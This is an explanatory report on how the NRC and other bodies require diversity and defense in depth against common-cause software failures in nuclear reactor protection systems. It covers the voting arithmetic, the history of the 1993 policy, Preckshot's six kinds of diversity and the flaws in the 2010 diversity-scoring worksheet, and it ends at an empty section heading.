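# Nuclear regulators' diversity and defense-in-depth requirements against software common-cause failure

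## How reactor protection works and why identical copies can fail together

A nuclear power plant's protection system detects dangerous conditions, shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling. Plants have several copies of it, which protect well against a burnt-out relay, a drifting sensor or a dead power supply. But copies that run the same software contain the same mistakes, so one mistake could make them all fail together. This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems, usually identical ones, fail from one shared cause. Under their diversity and defense-in-depth requirements, regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ask plant owners to assume that all the copies have failed at once and show that the plant would still protect the public, often with a backup of a different kind.

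### From the sensor to the control rods

Control rods absorb neutrons, and when they drop into the core the chain reaction stops. In pressurized-water reactors, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods up during operation, and cutting the current makes them fall. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a trip, or scram.

The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training chapter on plants designed by Combustion Engineering, describes the steps that lead to a reactor trip. Four sensors measure each important quantity, such as the pressure in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. Each sensor feeds its own channel, where an electronic switch called a bistable compares the reading with a set point, which for high pressure is 2,400 pounds per square inch. When the reading reaches the set point, the bistable cuts the current to its relays,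 and the relays open contacts in the logic circuits. There are six of these circuits, one for each possible pair of channels. If both channels in a pair have reached the set point for the same quantity, their circuit loses its current path and the breakers that feed the rod magnets open. High pressure in one channel and low water level in another will not trip the reactor.

Everything in this chain acts by losing current, so a total loss of power to the protection system also drops the rods. Emergency cooling instead needs current to start. In the plants covered by the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* (2009), the logic circuits send current to about 20 master relays, each of which operates up to four more relays that start pumps and move valves.

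In older plants all of this is hardware. The relay version for a large Westinghouse plant has about 750 relays with 4,000 contacts in fourteen cabinets, and the later solid-state version does the same work in six. In both, the sensor's signal is a voltage or current that varies with the pressure, and the set point is an adjustment on a circuit. A digital system turns the reading into a number, and a program running on a processor compares it with a stored limit. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a digital instrumentation and control (I&C) design in which one set of processors does the comparing and another does the voting.

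### Redundancy and the single-failure criterion

Redundancy means having several copies of the equipment so that the function survives the loss of one. Each separate, redundant set is called a division. Manuals for older US plants instead use the term "channel" for the part from the sensor to the bistable, and often "train" for the logic behind it.

With two-out-of-four voting, one faulty channel can neither block a needed trip nor cause a false one, even while another channel is being tested. With a single channel, a sensor stuck at a normal reading would leave the reactor unprotected. With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, a stuck sensor does no harm, but one false alarm shuts down the plant, and testing one channel leaves only the other in service. Three channels with two votes needed can tolerate one error of either sort. During a test, however, technicians put the tested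 channel into its tripped state, so a false alarm in either of the others shuts down the plant. With a fourth channel, technicians can bypass the one under test and keep two-out-of-three voting among the rest.

Some plants count votes differently. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a common arrangement, "one out of two taken twice", in which four sensors form two pairs and a trip requires a signal from at least one sensor in each pair.

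All these schemes are meant to meet the single-failure criterion, which requires that no single failure within the system prevent a needed protective action. Voting alone would not meet it if one fire or short circuit could reach two channels, so Westinghouse gave each channel its own cable routes, equipment racks and power source. Westinghouse's control systems use some signals from the protection channels, but only through isolation amplifiers, which keep an electrical fault on the control side from travelling back.

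Redundant channels protect well against random hardware faults, because a relay that wears out in channel A does not affect the relay in channel C. Technicians compare the four channels' readings of the same quantity, identify the one that differs, and can repair that channel before a second fails. The chance of several channels failing together is then roughly the product of their individual failure probabilities, which is very small.

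### One defect in every copy

A latent design defect is a mistake in hardware, software or specification that goes unnoticed until particular conditions trigger it. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff reviews of digital systems, lists the triggers as certain events, unexpected external stresses and plant conditions. According to the staff, redundant divisions may be vulnerable if they have identical requirements, designs or software, or unidentified dependencies.

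In a hypothetical case, a programmer treats any pressure reading above a certain range as a sign of a broken sensor and has the program keep the last good value instead. The range covers every event in the specification. An accident missing from the specification then pushes the pressure past the top of the range between one sample and the next. All four divisions discard their readings at practically the same moment, because their sensors measure the same water and their processors run the same code. The voting logic receives four normal values and does not detect the error, because voting can only catch a copy that disagrees with the others.

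Routine testing would not help much. In the Combustion Engineering plants, technicians move a test signal up or down to the set point, one bistable at a time, and check that the bistable responds. This test finds a stuck relay, but the invented program would pass it because the program behaves correctly at the set point. If the mistake is in the specification, a program can pass every test that engineers derive from it.

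The divisions can also fail together because they share equipment. Digital systems may share networks, controllers, power supplies and display stations, and one corrupted value on a network that all four divisions read could make all four respond incorrectly, even if their own programs were flawless. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, a paper to the NRC's commissioners from the agency's executive director for operations, Dorman (2022) called such failures less of a concern in analog equipment, which has no software and cannot combine as many functions.

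The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of four channels fails to respond to one real demand in a thousand, so that *p* = 0.001, and that the failures are independent. Two-out-of-four voting needs two working channels, so the function is lost only if three or all four fail:

P = 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ ≈ 0.000000004

The 4 is the number of ways exactly three channels can fail. The result is about four losses in a billion demands. If all four channels also share a defect that some plant condition triggers once in 10,000 demands, the total becomes 0.0001 plus the same four in a billion, which makes a loss about 25,000 times as likely. Each channel's own chance of failure rises only from 0.001 to 0.0011.

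The same sum for other arrangements gives these losses of function per million demands:

| Arrangement | Independent failures only | With the shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| One out of two | 1 | 101 |
| One out of two taken twice | 2 | 102 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 103 |
| Two out of four | 0.004 | 100 |

Adding a second channel lowers the figures in both columns. After that, the right-hand column stays at about 100 whatever the designer does with the copies. A fifth channel would cut the independent losses by a further factor of 800 but barely change the total. Making each channel ten times as reliable would barely change it either. For the shared defect to contribute as little as the independent failures, its trigger would have to occur less than once in 250 million demands.

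The one in 10,000 figure is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. According to Dorman's paper, there is still too little experience to establish confidence in any probability for these failures in digital systems. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure, though, because even at one in a million the shared defect would account for nearly all the losses in the two-out-of-four system.

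### Diversity, defense in depth and the design basis

Diversity might help where adding more copies does not. It means performing a safety function in ways different enough that one defect is unlikely to disable them all. Criterion 22 of the NRC's general design criteria requires designers to use techniques such as functional diversity, or diversity in component design and principles of operation, "to the extent practical".

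Functional diversity often means detecting the same accident by measuring different effects. When steam leaks from a steam generator inside the containment building, pressure rises in the building and falls in the generator, and the Combustion Engineering system can trip the reactor on either change. This helps protect against sensor failures, but if one program processes both readings, a defect in the shared code could still disable both trips.

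Calvert Cliffs, a plant in Maryland, has diversity further down the protection chain. If its trip breakers failed to open after the plant lost its normal way of removing heat, the core would keep producing full power while the plant removed only about 5 percent of it. Pressure would rise, and above 3,500 pounds per square inch the head of the reactor vessel could lift. The plant's risk study attributed 33 percent of the estimated core-melt frequency to events in which the reactor fails to trip. The dominant sequence was a breaker failure that involved no software. US rules now require pressurized-water reactors of this design to have an additional shutdown system, independent of the first. The one at Calvert Cliffs monitors four pressure channels and, when two of them exceed 2,450 pounds per square inch, cuts power to the rods at a different set of switches. Such a system is called a diverse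 backup, meaning equipment or operator action that is unlikely to share the main system's failure and that performs the same function or another that protects the plant.

Defense in depth is the broader principle of using successive layers of protection, all of which must fail before harm reaches the public. The ordinary control system keeps the plant steady, the protection system trips the reactor if that fails, emergency cooling removes the remaining heat, and operators can intervene by hand. Layers count as separate only if a single fault cannot disable two of them. NRC staff point out that digital equipment also makes this harder to ensure, because a digital modification can combine previously separate functions.

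Besides preventing a needed safety action, a common-cause failure can start one that is not needed, which is called a spurious actuation. An unnecessary reactor trip interrupts electricity generation, but other spurious actuations can do more harm. In the Combustion Engineering design, the high-pressure trip also opens relief valves on the pressurizer. A shared defect that produced a false high-pressure signal in two channels would therefore shut down the reactor and start releasing coolant at the same time. NRC reviewers treat a spurious actuation as the start of an event, whereas they assume that a loss of function coincides with some other event or with normal operation.

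The events come from the plant's design basis, the set of conditions that designers must plan for. Some, such as a turbine trip or a loss of outside power, are likely to happen at least once in a plant's life. Others, such as a break in a cooling pipe, are accidents that designers postulate but do not expect. Beyond-design-basis events are possible events that designers judged too unlikely to consider fully. The design basis includes random single failures because some will probably occur during the plant's life. Since 1993 the NRC has treated common-cause failures of digital systems as beyond-design-basis events.

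That classification lets an applicant use best-estimate analysis, which calculates the plant's response from realistic rather than deliberately pessimistic assumptions. This makes it easier to show that the plant would cope. The NRC has proposed adding definitions of both kinds of event to its regulations, which may soon give the boundary between them a firmer legal form. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the proposal is part of a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing.

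### Why plants want digital systems anyway

Analog equipment is getting hard to keep in service. Zhang and colleagues list signals that drift, high maintenance costs, obsolete parts and a shortage of suppliers, and they credit digital systems with better monitoring, processing and testing. Some of the improvement in testing came before software, when Westinghouse's solid-state logic cut the time to test one train from four hours to about one. Westinghouse's later Eagle-21 system tests itself continuously while the reactor runs.

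Digital systems may also be safer overall, even counting common-cause failures. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a digital trip system with four divisions would fail about 1.3 times in a million demands, compared with 4.3 for an analog system with two trains. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of digital technology, because the digital design also had twice as many divisions. The software estimate also came from a method developed at Idaho National Laboratory to give rough figures when test data are scarce.

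## Why regulators assume that the software will fail

Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 failures in a million demands would satisfy almost any regulator who believed it. But according to Dorman, NRC staff cannot accept a claim that good design has made common-cause failure improbable as a reason to leave the most important digital systems unprotected against it. The staff doubt that anyone can yet calculate how often identical copies of a program will fail together, so they ask what would happen to the plant if the copies did. Engineers can answer this fairly well because the answer depends on heat, pressure and time, not on mistakes that nobody has found.

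### Why the odds are hard to calculate

Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from past failures because relays of one type, for example, wear out at a fairly steady rate. Software doesn't wear out, and it does the same thing every time it has the same inputs and stored values, so engineers call its failures systematic. Any randomness comes from whether the plant produces the condition that triggers a defect, and the frequency of that condition is hard to estimate without knowing what it is.

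Engineers also cannot test every condition. Suppose a program reads ten measurements, each as a 12-bit number. There are 2¹²⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁶. A machine running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly one in three billion of them. Even that count leaves out the program's memory of earlier readings. NRC staff hold that digital systems, except for a few simple devices, have too many ways to fail for anyone to test the systems fully or list every possible failure.

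Engineers can still test a sample. If a program fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. For one in a million, they need about three million. At ten minutes per simulated accident, 30,000 tests take seven months and three million take 57 years. Strictly, engineers must start the count again after any correction to the program.

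Even those figures hold only if the tests resemble the demands that will really arise in the plant, and I think this assumption is the weakest point in any such estimate.

The hypothetical program that discards high pressure readings could pass all 30,000 tests, because its specification omits the accident that defeats it. Operating experience has a similar limit. If a hundred reactors ran identical software and each needed one trip a year, collecting 30,000 demands would take 300 years, and most would come from ordinary events such as turbine trips.

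All four divisions passed their reviews, but this adds little assurance because they run copies of one design, which one team wrote from one specification. Any error the reviewers missed in one copy is also in the other three.

A diverse backup considerably reduces the testing needed to show that a system is reliable. About 300 failure-free tests are enough to show, with the same confidence, that a system fails less than once in 100 demands. If a main system fails once in 10,000 demands and its backup once in 100, both would fail together about once in a million demands. Showing the two rates individually would take about 30,300 tests, instead of three million to show the combined rate directly. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the systems fail independently, which engineers cannot establish by testing each one separately.

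The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electric utilities, accepts part of this argument. It agrees that good processes cannot guarantee perfect results and that engineers generally cannot prove software free of defects. But it disagrees that this calls for a diverse backup, because diversity adds complexity and does little against mistakes in the requirements.

The argument also shows only that nobody can demonstrate a very low probability of failure, which does not mean the probability is high. Better testing would not close this gap. A carefully written program may contain no defect that a real accident would trigger, in which case the backup protects against nothing. The case for assuming failure therefore rests on how much harm a failure could cause as well as on ignorance of its probability.

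### A concern older than the software

Regulators worried about common-cause failure before protection systems had any software. Dorman dates the concern to the mid-1960s. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, asked the reactor manufacturers to examine their designs systematically for such failures. General Electric responded with an analysis of the protection and control instruments in its boiling-water reactors.

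Two years later the AEC issued the final version of its General Design Criteria, the basic requirements for US reactors. The introduction admits that the criteria are incomplete and lists, among the matters still needing work, "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems and in the systems that control the chain reaction. Applicants must consider these failures anyway.

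Criterion 22 is looser than the later debate might suggest. It requires that accidents, maintenance, testing and similar conditions not cause redundant channels to lose the protection function, but lets an applicant justify the design "on some other defined basis". It calls for diversity only as far as practical, and does not mention software or require a separate backup. Criterion 26 is much firmer about the physical means of controlling the reactor. It requires two independent systems of different design principles, one of them using control rods. The other usually adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water.

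Applicants began proposing digital protection systems in the 1970s. One application was for RESAR-414, a Westinghouse design with a computer-based Integrated Protection System. In NUREG-0493, published in March 1979, NRC staff assessed what would happen if a software fault disabled redundant equipment in that design. According to the NRC's 2012 review guidance, the defense relied on a specified degree of separation between the layers of protection. This work was the start of the diversity assessment, in which an applicant postulates common-cause failures and shows how the plant copes.

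Fifteen years later, the NRC's *NUREG/CR-6303* (1994) set out a fuller method and explained why software needed special treatment. It argued that common-cause failures in analog equipment usually come from slow processes such as corrosion or wear, which technicians have a chance to notice, while a software defect gives no such warning. The distinction is useful, but the report went too far in describing analog protection systems as having no potential for common-cause failure, since events at two US plants had already shown that they did.

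### When reactors did not shut down

On June 28, 1980, operators were shutting down Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, for maintenance. When they pressed the scram buttons at about a third of full power, 76 of the 185 control rods failed to go in fully. In these reactors, water pressure drives the rods in from below, and the water they displace must flow into pipes that should be empty. Water had collected in those pipes, and instruments on a connected tank gave no warning. The operators needed several more attempts, over about a quarter of an hour, to insert all the rods.

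The failure at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey was closer to the protection system itself. On February 25, 1983, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the system correctly sent a trip signal, but neither of the two trip breakers opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then found that the breakers had also failed to open three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

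The automatic signal cut the current to a device on each breaker, which should have released the breaker, but poor maintenance had left both devices sticking. The manual button also sent current to a separate coil, which opened the breakers. Salem clearly shows the value of diversity, because the method that supplied current worked when the one that removed it failed. It also shows that parts can wear slowly and still fail without timely warning.

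In 1984 the NRC issued a rule, 10 CFR 50.62, on what it calls anticipated transients without scram. These are fairly common disturbances, such as a loss of normal cooling-water supply, in which the reactor then fails to shut down. The rule requires:

- in all pressurized-water reactors, diverse equipment that starts the auxiliary water supply to the steam generators and trips the turbine
- in pressurized-water reactors from Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, a diverse scram system as well
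- in boiling-water reactors, a diverse way to trigger rod insertion, a system for injecting boron, and automatic tripping of the pumps that recirculate water through the core

The required diversity begins at the sensor's output, so the backup may use the same sensors as the main system. The added trigger for rod insertion would not have helped at Browns Ferry, where the signal worked but the water displaced by the rod drives had nowhere to go. The boron system and the pump trip would have been the useful protections there.

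The rule is a partial precedent for the later policy on software. It requires plants to cope with a failed shutdown whatever the cause, and the NRC did not require all the new equipment to meet the highest quality class. But the NRC wrote the rule after real failures and with risk estimates available, whereas it would soon ask for similar protection against software failure based on an argument.

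### What the Commissioners changed in 1993

By 1991 manufacturers were designing new reactors around digital systems, and NRC staff told the Commission, the agency's governing body, that existing rules did not adequately cover these systems. The staff named quality and diversity as the two main defenses and said they intended to require some diversity, such as a reliable analog backup. A June 1992 draft called for a backup system not based on software.

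The final proposal went to the commissioners in April 1993 as one of 42 issues in *Policy, Technical, and Licensing Issues Pertaining to Evolutionary and Advanced Light-Water Reactor Designs* (SECY-93-087, 1993), by Taylor, the agency's executive director for operations. The staff had found a consensus among computer scientists and software engineers that safety-critical software should have a different kind of backup, because the software's reliability was hard to quantify. EPRI had also told the staff that no accepted standard existed for measuring software reliability, and its own requirements for new plants included hardwired manual controls.

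After comments from industry and the agency's advisory committee, Taylor no longer asked for a backup free of software. Simple digital equipment was acceptable if the same failure was unlikely to affect it, and the defense had to be adequate but did not have to be equivalent to the main system. The staff still wanted a set of safety-grade displays and manual controls in the control room, wired to the lowest practical level of the system. "Safety-grade" equipment is expensive because it must meet the strictest requirements for design, manufacture and testing.

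The Commission approved the staff's proposal in part on July 21, 1993. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* records two main changes, the first of which classed software common-cause failures as beyond-design-basis events. Applicants could therefore analyze them with realistic assumptions. A reviewer can accept normal power, temperature and flow as the starting point, whereas a conventional accident analysis would set each of them unfavorably. Plants usually have more time before damage under realistic conditions, which can allow operators to work a backup by hand when it would otherwise have to act automatically.

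The commissioners also removed the requirement that the backup displays and controls be safety-grade, and turned the detailed wiring requirements into general guidance for staff to apply case by case. They explained the first change in the memorandum but carelessly left the words "safety grade" in the fourth of the policy's four points, which covers these displays and controls. NRC staff later omitted those words when quoting the point.

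These changes made the policy much easier to meet but kept its central assumption. The policy treats software common-cause failure as a beyond-design-basis event. Such events are supposed to be very unlikely, yet the NRC's staff maintain that nobody can predict how likely a software common-cause failure is. The classification is best read as a judgment about how much proof to demand, since it was not based on an estimated frequency.

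### The National Academies study

The NRC asked for an outside opinion, and in 1997 a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, published *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*. The committee found the assumption of common-cause software failure credible and consistent with engineering practice. It recommended that the NRC keep the assumption and supported the basic requirement for diversity.

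The committee was more critical of what the NRC might accept as diverse. It advised against relying on different programming languages, design teams or vendors' nameplates when the products meet the same functional requirements. It preferred functional diversity, different hardware and different operating systems.

The committee was less pessimistic than the NRC's staff about estimating the probability of software failure. It wanted plant risk studies to include software failures and thought that engineers could obtain bounded estimates from valid random testing and expert judgment. A bound may be enough for some decisions, because the exact failure rate does not matter if a plant's risk stays acceptable even when the analyst assumes a very high rate. The NRC adopted a version of this reasoning when it expanded its policy in 2023. The committee's endorsement therefore supports postulating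 failure as a default, but gives less support to the idea that probability estimates can never have a role.

### Regulation, policy and guidance

Much of what people call the NRC's diversity requirement is not in a regulation. The documents have different legal force:

| Document | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| General Design Criterion 22 | Regulation | Diversity as far as practical |
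| 10 CFR 50.55a(h) | Regulation | Compliance with industry standards on single failures, manual controls and related matters |
| 10 CFR 50.62 | Regulation | Diverse equipment for a failed shutdown |
| The 1993 memorandum, expanded in 2023 | Commission policy | A diversity assessment of digital systems, and independent controls and displays |
| Branch Technical Position 7-19 | Staff guidance | Criteria that reviewers use to judge the assessment |

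Under 10 CFR 50.55a(h), the standard that applies to a plant depends on when its construction permit was issued. Plants with permits from before 1971 may follow their own licensing basis, and those with permits from 1971 to May 1999 may use a 1971 standard instead of the 1991 one.

An applicant need not follow the staff guidance, but must identify where its design departs from it and show that the alternative satisfies the regulations. The staff, however, need the Commission's approval to deviate from its policy. Dorman noted that the fourth point, on control-room displays and manual controls, implements existing regulations, so a plant that wants to omit them would need an exemption or an approved alternative. No regulation spells out the rest of the diversity assessment in the same way, which has made it easier for the Commission to change, since a new policy does not require a rulemaking.

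### What the 2026 proposal would change

The licensing overhaul that Patel described would leave most of this legal basis in place. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), carries out a May 2025 executive order that directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale.

In explaining the proposal, the NRC singles out Criterion 28, on reactivity limits, for revision and describes no new wording for Criterion 22. But applicants could depart from any of the criteria by justifying the departure in their application, without a separate exemption request. The NRC says its review of the justification would not change, so the practical effect on Criterion 22, which is already flexible, may be small.

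Plants can already propose alternatives to 10 CFR 50.55a(h) if they show that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that compliance would cause hardship without a compensating benefit. The proposal would extend that option to the whole of section 50.55a and keep both tests. It would not change how the NRC treats the failed-shutdown events in 10 CFR 50.62.

The new definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events could matter more. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), described the thresholds in the accompanying draft guidance. Events that begin at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would be design-basis events. Those between that frequency and once in a million reactor-years would be beyond-design-basis events, as would any that a regulation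 names, such as failed shutdowns. Applicants could ignore rarer events unless a regulation requires them to be considered.

Software failures are hard to classify under this scheme. Its thresholds sort events by how often they begin, so they do not directly cover a software failure that coincides with an event such as a turbine trip. A spurious actuation does begin an event, but an applicant might argue that one caused by software is too rare to count. The reviewer would then have to ask again how the applicant estimated that frequency.

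The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the rulemaking but questioned a statement in the draft guidance that compliance with the existing licensing rules inherently provides adequate defense in depth. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors. It suggested a separate assessment for advanced reactors, some of which combine protection and other safety functions in one system.

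The proposal would also revise 10 CFR 50.59, which determines when a plant may change its equipment without the NRC's prior approval. Plant owners could use risk estimates to show that a change barely raises the likelihood of an accident or malfunction. They would still need a license amendment if a digital upgrade could cause a malfunction with a result that the plant's safety analysis did not cover, as a software common-cause failure might. The NRC asked the public whether the revisions deal adequately with digital systems.

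The NRC published the proposal on July 16, 2026, and allowed 45 days for comments. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported in August that staff had held three online meetings on it, and that the topics included the changes to section 50.55a. According to Patel, NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

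## Which kinds of difference count as diversity

Under the NRC's policy, an applicant that relies on a diverse backup must document why the main system's failure is unlikely to affect the backup. Any two systems share something, even if only the accident analysis behind them, and a defect in what they share could disable both. The applicant therefore has to show that the systems differ where defects are likely.

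### Six kinds of difference

The NRC's categories come from Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), the full title of NUREG/CR-6303. Preckshot, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, divided diversity into six kinds and ranked several forms of each by how much they help:

| Kind | Strongest form | Weakest form |
|---|---|---|
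| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms | Different speeds of response |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
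| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | Different programming languages |

An analog backup to a digital protection system is the clearest case of design diversity. Analog circuits run no code, so the two systems cannot share a faulty program, processor or operating system. They can still share mistakes made before either was designed. If the accident analysis gives the wrong pressure limit, engineers will build that limit into both.

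Equipment diversity means doing similar jobs with different equipment. One trip computer might use an Intel processor and another a Motorola processor of a different architecture. The two systems then need different compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for the processor, so a compiler bug in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Preckshot considered this a very powerful form of diversity. But engineers can often run the same source code on both machines, in which case both contain any mistake in that code.

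Functionally diverse systems act on the plant in different ways. For example, dropping control rods and injecting boron both stop the chain reaction, and a jammed rod does not prevent boron injection. But if one computer triggers both actions, a failure in that computer could prevent both.

Preckshot was more doubtful about systems that differ only in whether they act by cutting or supplying a current. That difference helped at Salem, but in a program it can be just one inverted instruction, which adds almost no protection.

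Human diversity covers the people who design, build and maintain the equipment. If different technicians calibrate the sensors in different divisions, one person's mistake is less likely to affect all four. For design work, Preckshot ranked a different management team above different programmers, because managers control resources and set the attitude to quality. He found human diversity the hardest kind to assess. A company new to reactor protection will probably approach the job differently from an experienced one, but may also make basic mistakes that the experienced company would avoid.

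Signal diversity is Preckshot's name for what engineers often call functional diversity, which means detecting one event from different measurements. In a boiling-water reactor, a pulse of pressure collapses some steam bubbles in the core, which speeds up the chain reaction. Either a pressure sensor or a neutron detector could therefore reveal the event, and a faulty batch of pressure sensors would not disable the neutron detectors. Signal diversity also helps when accident conditions distort a reading in a way nobody foresaw. Engineers cannot design against such a distortion directly, so Preckshot recommended providing another way to detect the event. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) recommends diverse measurements for a similar reason, to give the processors that compare readings with set points a backup source of information.

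Software diversity means having different teams write different programs for the same safety goal. It protects against one team's coding errors, though the sparse evidence available to Preckshot suggested that teams working from the same requirements too often make similar mistakes. Two programs on the same operating system can also fail together if the operating system fails. Preckshot ranked differences in programming language last because modern languages offer similar features and have little effect on a program's logic or timing.

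He did not expect any one kind of difference to settle most cases. A non-digital backup to a digital system would easily count as diverse. Two digital systems on different computers from different manufacturers would count only if they also had diverse software, or some diversity of both function and signal. If one developer built both systems on similar equipment, they would probably need diverse software as well as diverse functions or signals.

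### Why a different vendor is weak evidence

Using different vendors has some value because they usually have different staff and habits, but their equipment can still contain the same parts. Many computers use the same chips. In the most extreme case Preckshot described, two suppliers buy the same circuit boards from a third company and sell them under their own labels. He therefore ranked two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above two manufacturers' versions of the same design.

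Different vendors may also receive the same specification from the plant. In the earlier hypothetical case, a program discarded high pressure readings because the specification omitted an accident. A second vendor, working from the same list of events, might easily write the same check. A backup that measured temperature would not depend on that pressure range, and it would trip the reactor if the accident also heated the water enough. It can help even if nobody knows about the defect, so it is a stronger defense than a second program that reads the same pressure signal.

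Simpler technology also helps because it has far fewer ways to fail and engineers can test it much more thoroughly. An analog comparator, for example, has no stored values and no rule for discarding readings. But it will still act at the wrong pressure if its set point is wrong. Measuring another quantity and using simpler equipment protect against different mistakes, so a good backup does both where the plant allows it.

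Applicants did not always choose the stronger forms. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), also called NUREG/CR-7007, reports that plant owners who applied Preckshot's method to digital upgrades typically concluded that claiming human diversity carried the least regulatory uncertainty, because the NRC had not said which combinations of the other kinds it would accept. The 1994 method had left open a question that appears in the report's foreword: "how much diversity is enough?"

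### Three strategies and a missing fourth

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who wrote most of the 2010 report, studied designs used in nine nuclear plants outside the United States and in spacecraft, aircraft, chemical plants and railways. They grouped the designs by technology, because a difference in technology is easy to see and tends to come with other differences.

They expanded Preckshot's list to 25 forms of diversity by splitting equipment into two kinds, manufacturer and processing hardware. Each of their strategies combines some of these forms. Designers get some of them automatically from the choice of technology and must add the rest deliberately:

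| Strategy | Main difference | Example | Deliberate forms | Automatic forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Different technologies | Digital main system and analog backup, as at Sizewell in Britain | 7 | 11 |
| B | Different approaches within one technology | Microprocessors and programmable logic chips, as at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland | 9 | 8 |
| C | Different architectures within one approach | Two kinds of microprocessor | 12 | 2 |

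The programmable logic chips are usually field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). A microprocessor executes a list of instructions, whereas engineers configure an FPGA's circuits to carry out a fixed set of operations, many at the same time.

The table shows that the more similar the two systems' technologies are, the more differences the designer must add. An analog backup differs from a computer in so many ways that the designer has little to add. If both systems use microprocessors, the designer must also choose different processor architectures, operating software and program logic. All three strategies require diverse signals and functions, although the researchers acknowledged that the available measurements and the plant's behavior limit how diverse these can be.

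A possible Strategy D would run different programs on the same platform, as the Space Shuttle did with its main and backup flight software and Austria's railways did with a signaling system. Giving the programs different inputs may make it less likely that the same condition triggers a defect in both, but a hardware defect or a fault in the shared operating software could still stop both. The researchers did not develop a baseline for Strategy D because the argument for it would have to depend on factors other than diversity, such as operating experience and platform quality.

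### Turning differences into a score

The 2010 report also contains a worksheet that gives a design a single score for diversity. The calculation has three steps.

First, the worksheet gives each form a weight according to its rank. If a kind of diversity has *N* forms, the form ranked *r* gets

w = (*N* − *r* + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + *N*)

The weights are therefore 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for a kind with four forms, and 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167 for a kind with three.

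Second, the researchers weighted each kind of difference by how often it was used in 15 strategies, eight from reactors, three from other industries, and four from research or regulatory positions. Each weight is the number of uses divided by the largest number possible. The weights are 1.0 for design, 0.867 for signal, 0.733 for software, 0.683 for human, 0.644 for processing hardware, 0.6 for function, and 0.25 for manufacturer.

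Third, the worksheet adds the weights of the forms present within each kind, multiplies each sum by the weight of that kind, and adds the results. The 15 strategies had an average total of 2.71, so the worksheet divides each total by 2.71 and treats a score of 1.0 as a pass.

In the report's worked example, a digital protection system for a pressurized-water reactor already has diverse functions and signals and some diverse logic:

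(0.833 × 0.6) + (0.833 × 0.867) + (0.4 × 0.733) = 1.52

Dividing by 2.71 gives 0.56, which is a fail. Adding a backup based on a different technology raises the score to 1.28.

Most of that improvement comes from marking the technologies as different, because the worksheet then automatically gives credit for different manufacturers, processors, design teams and program logic as well. These credits alone are worth 0.90, so the design almost passes before it has any diversity of function or signal. The user can remove a credit that does not apply, but otherwise the worksheet counts closely related differences several times. Preckshot had warned that his categories overlap and that he had separated them only for convenience.

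The NRC's 2024 review guidance states that the method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole basis for justifying a design. To benchmark it, engineers would need to compare the scores of many pairs of systems with how often those pairs failed together. The researchers had no such data. Instead, they assumed that designers use the most effective kinds of diversity most often, and they left out designs that did not rely on diversity. They did check the method against two backups of the sort the NRC had accepted, which scored 1.07 and 1.24. That comparison shows that the worksheet roughly reproduces the NRC's earlier judgments, which might be wrong.

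The low weight for manufacturers is mostly an artifact of how the researchers divided the counts, so it is poor evidence that vendors matter less than technology. All 15 strategies used exactly one form of manufacturer diversity, just as all 15 used one main form of design diversity. The researchers divided the design count by one but the manufacturer count by four, as though a pair of systems could have both the same manufacturer and different ones. Dividing both counts by one would have given both kinds of diversity a weight of 1.0. The case against relying on different vendors for diversity therefore rests on Preckshot's engineering argument, not on the weight.

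The pass mark is also uncertain. It is an average, which is an odd choice for a minimum because some of the strategies averaged must fall below it. The report also gives its value as 2.59, 2.71 and 2.86 in different places. With the report's own weights, the baseline versions of Strategies A and B score 1.40 and 1.32, and both pass whichever value is used. Strategy C, which the researchers recommended as adequate, scores 1.03 with the lowest value, 0.98 with the middle one and 0.93 with the highest, so it passes only with the lowest.

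### Diversity without independence

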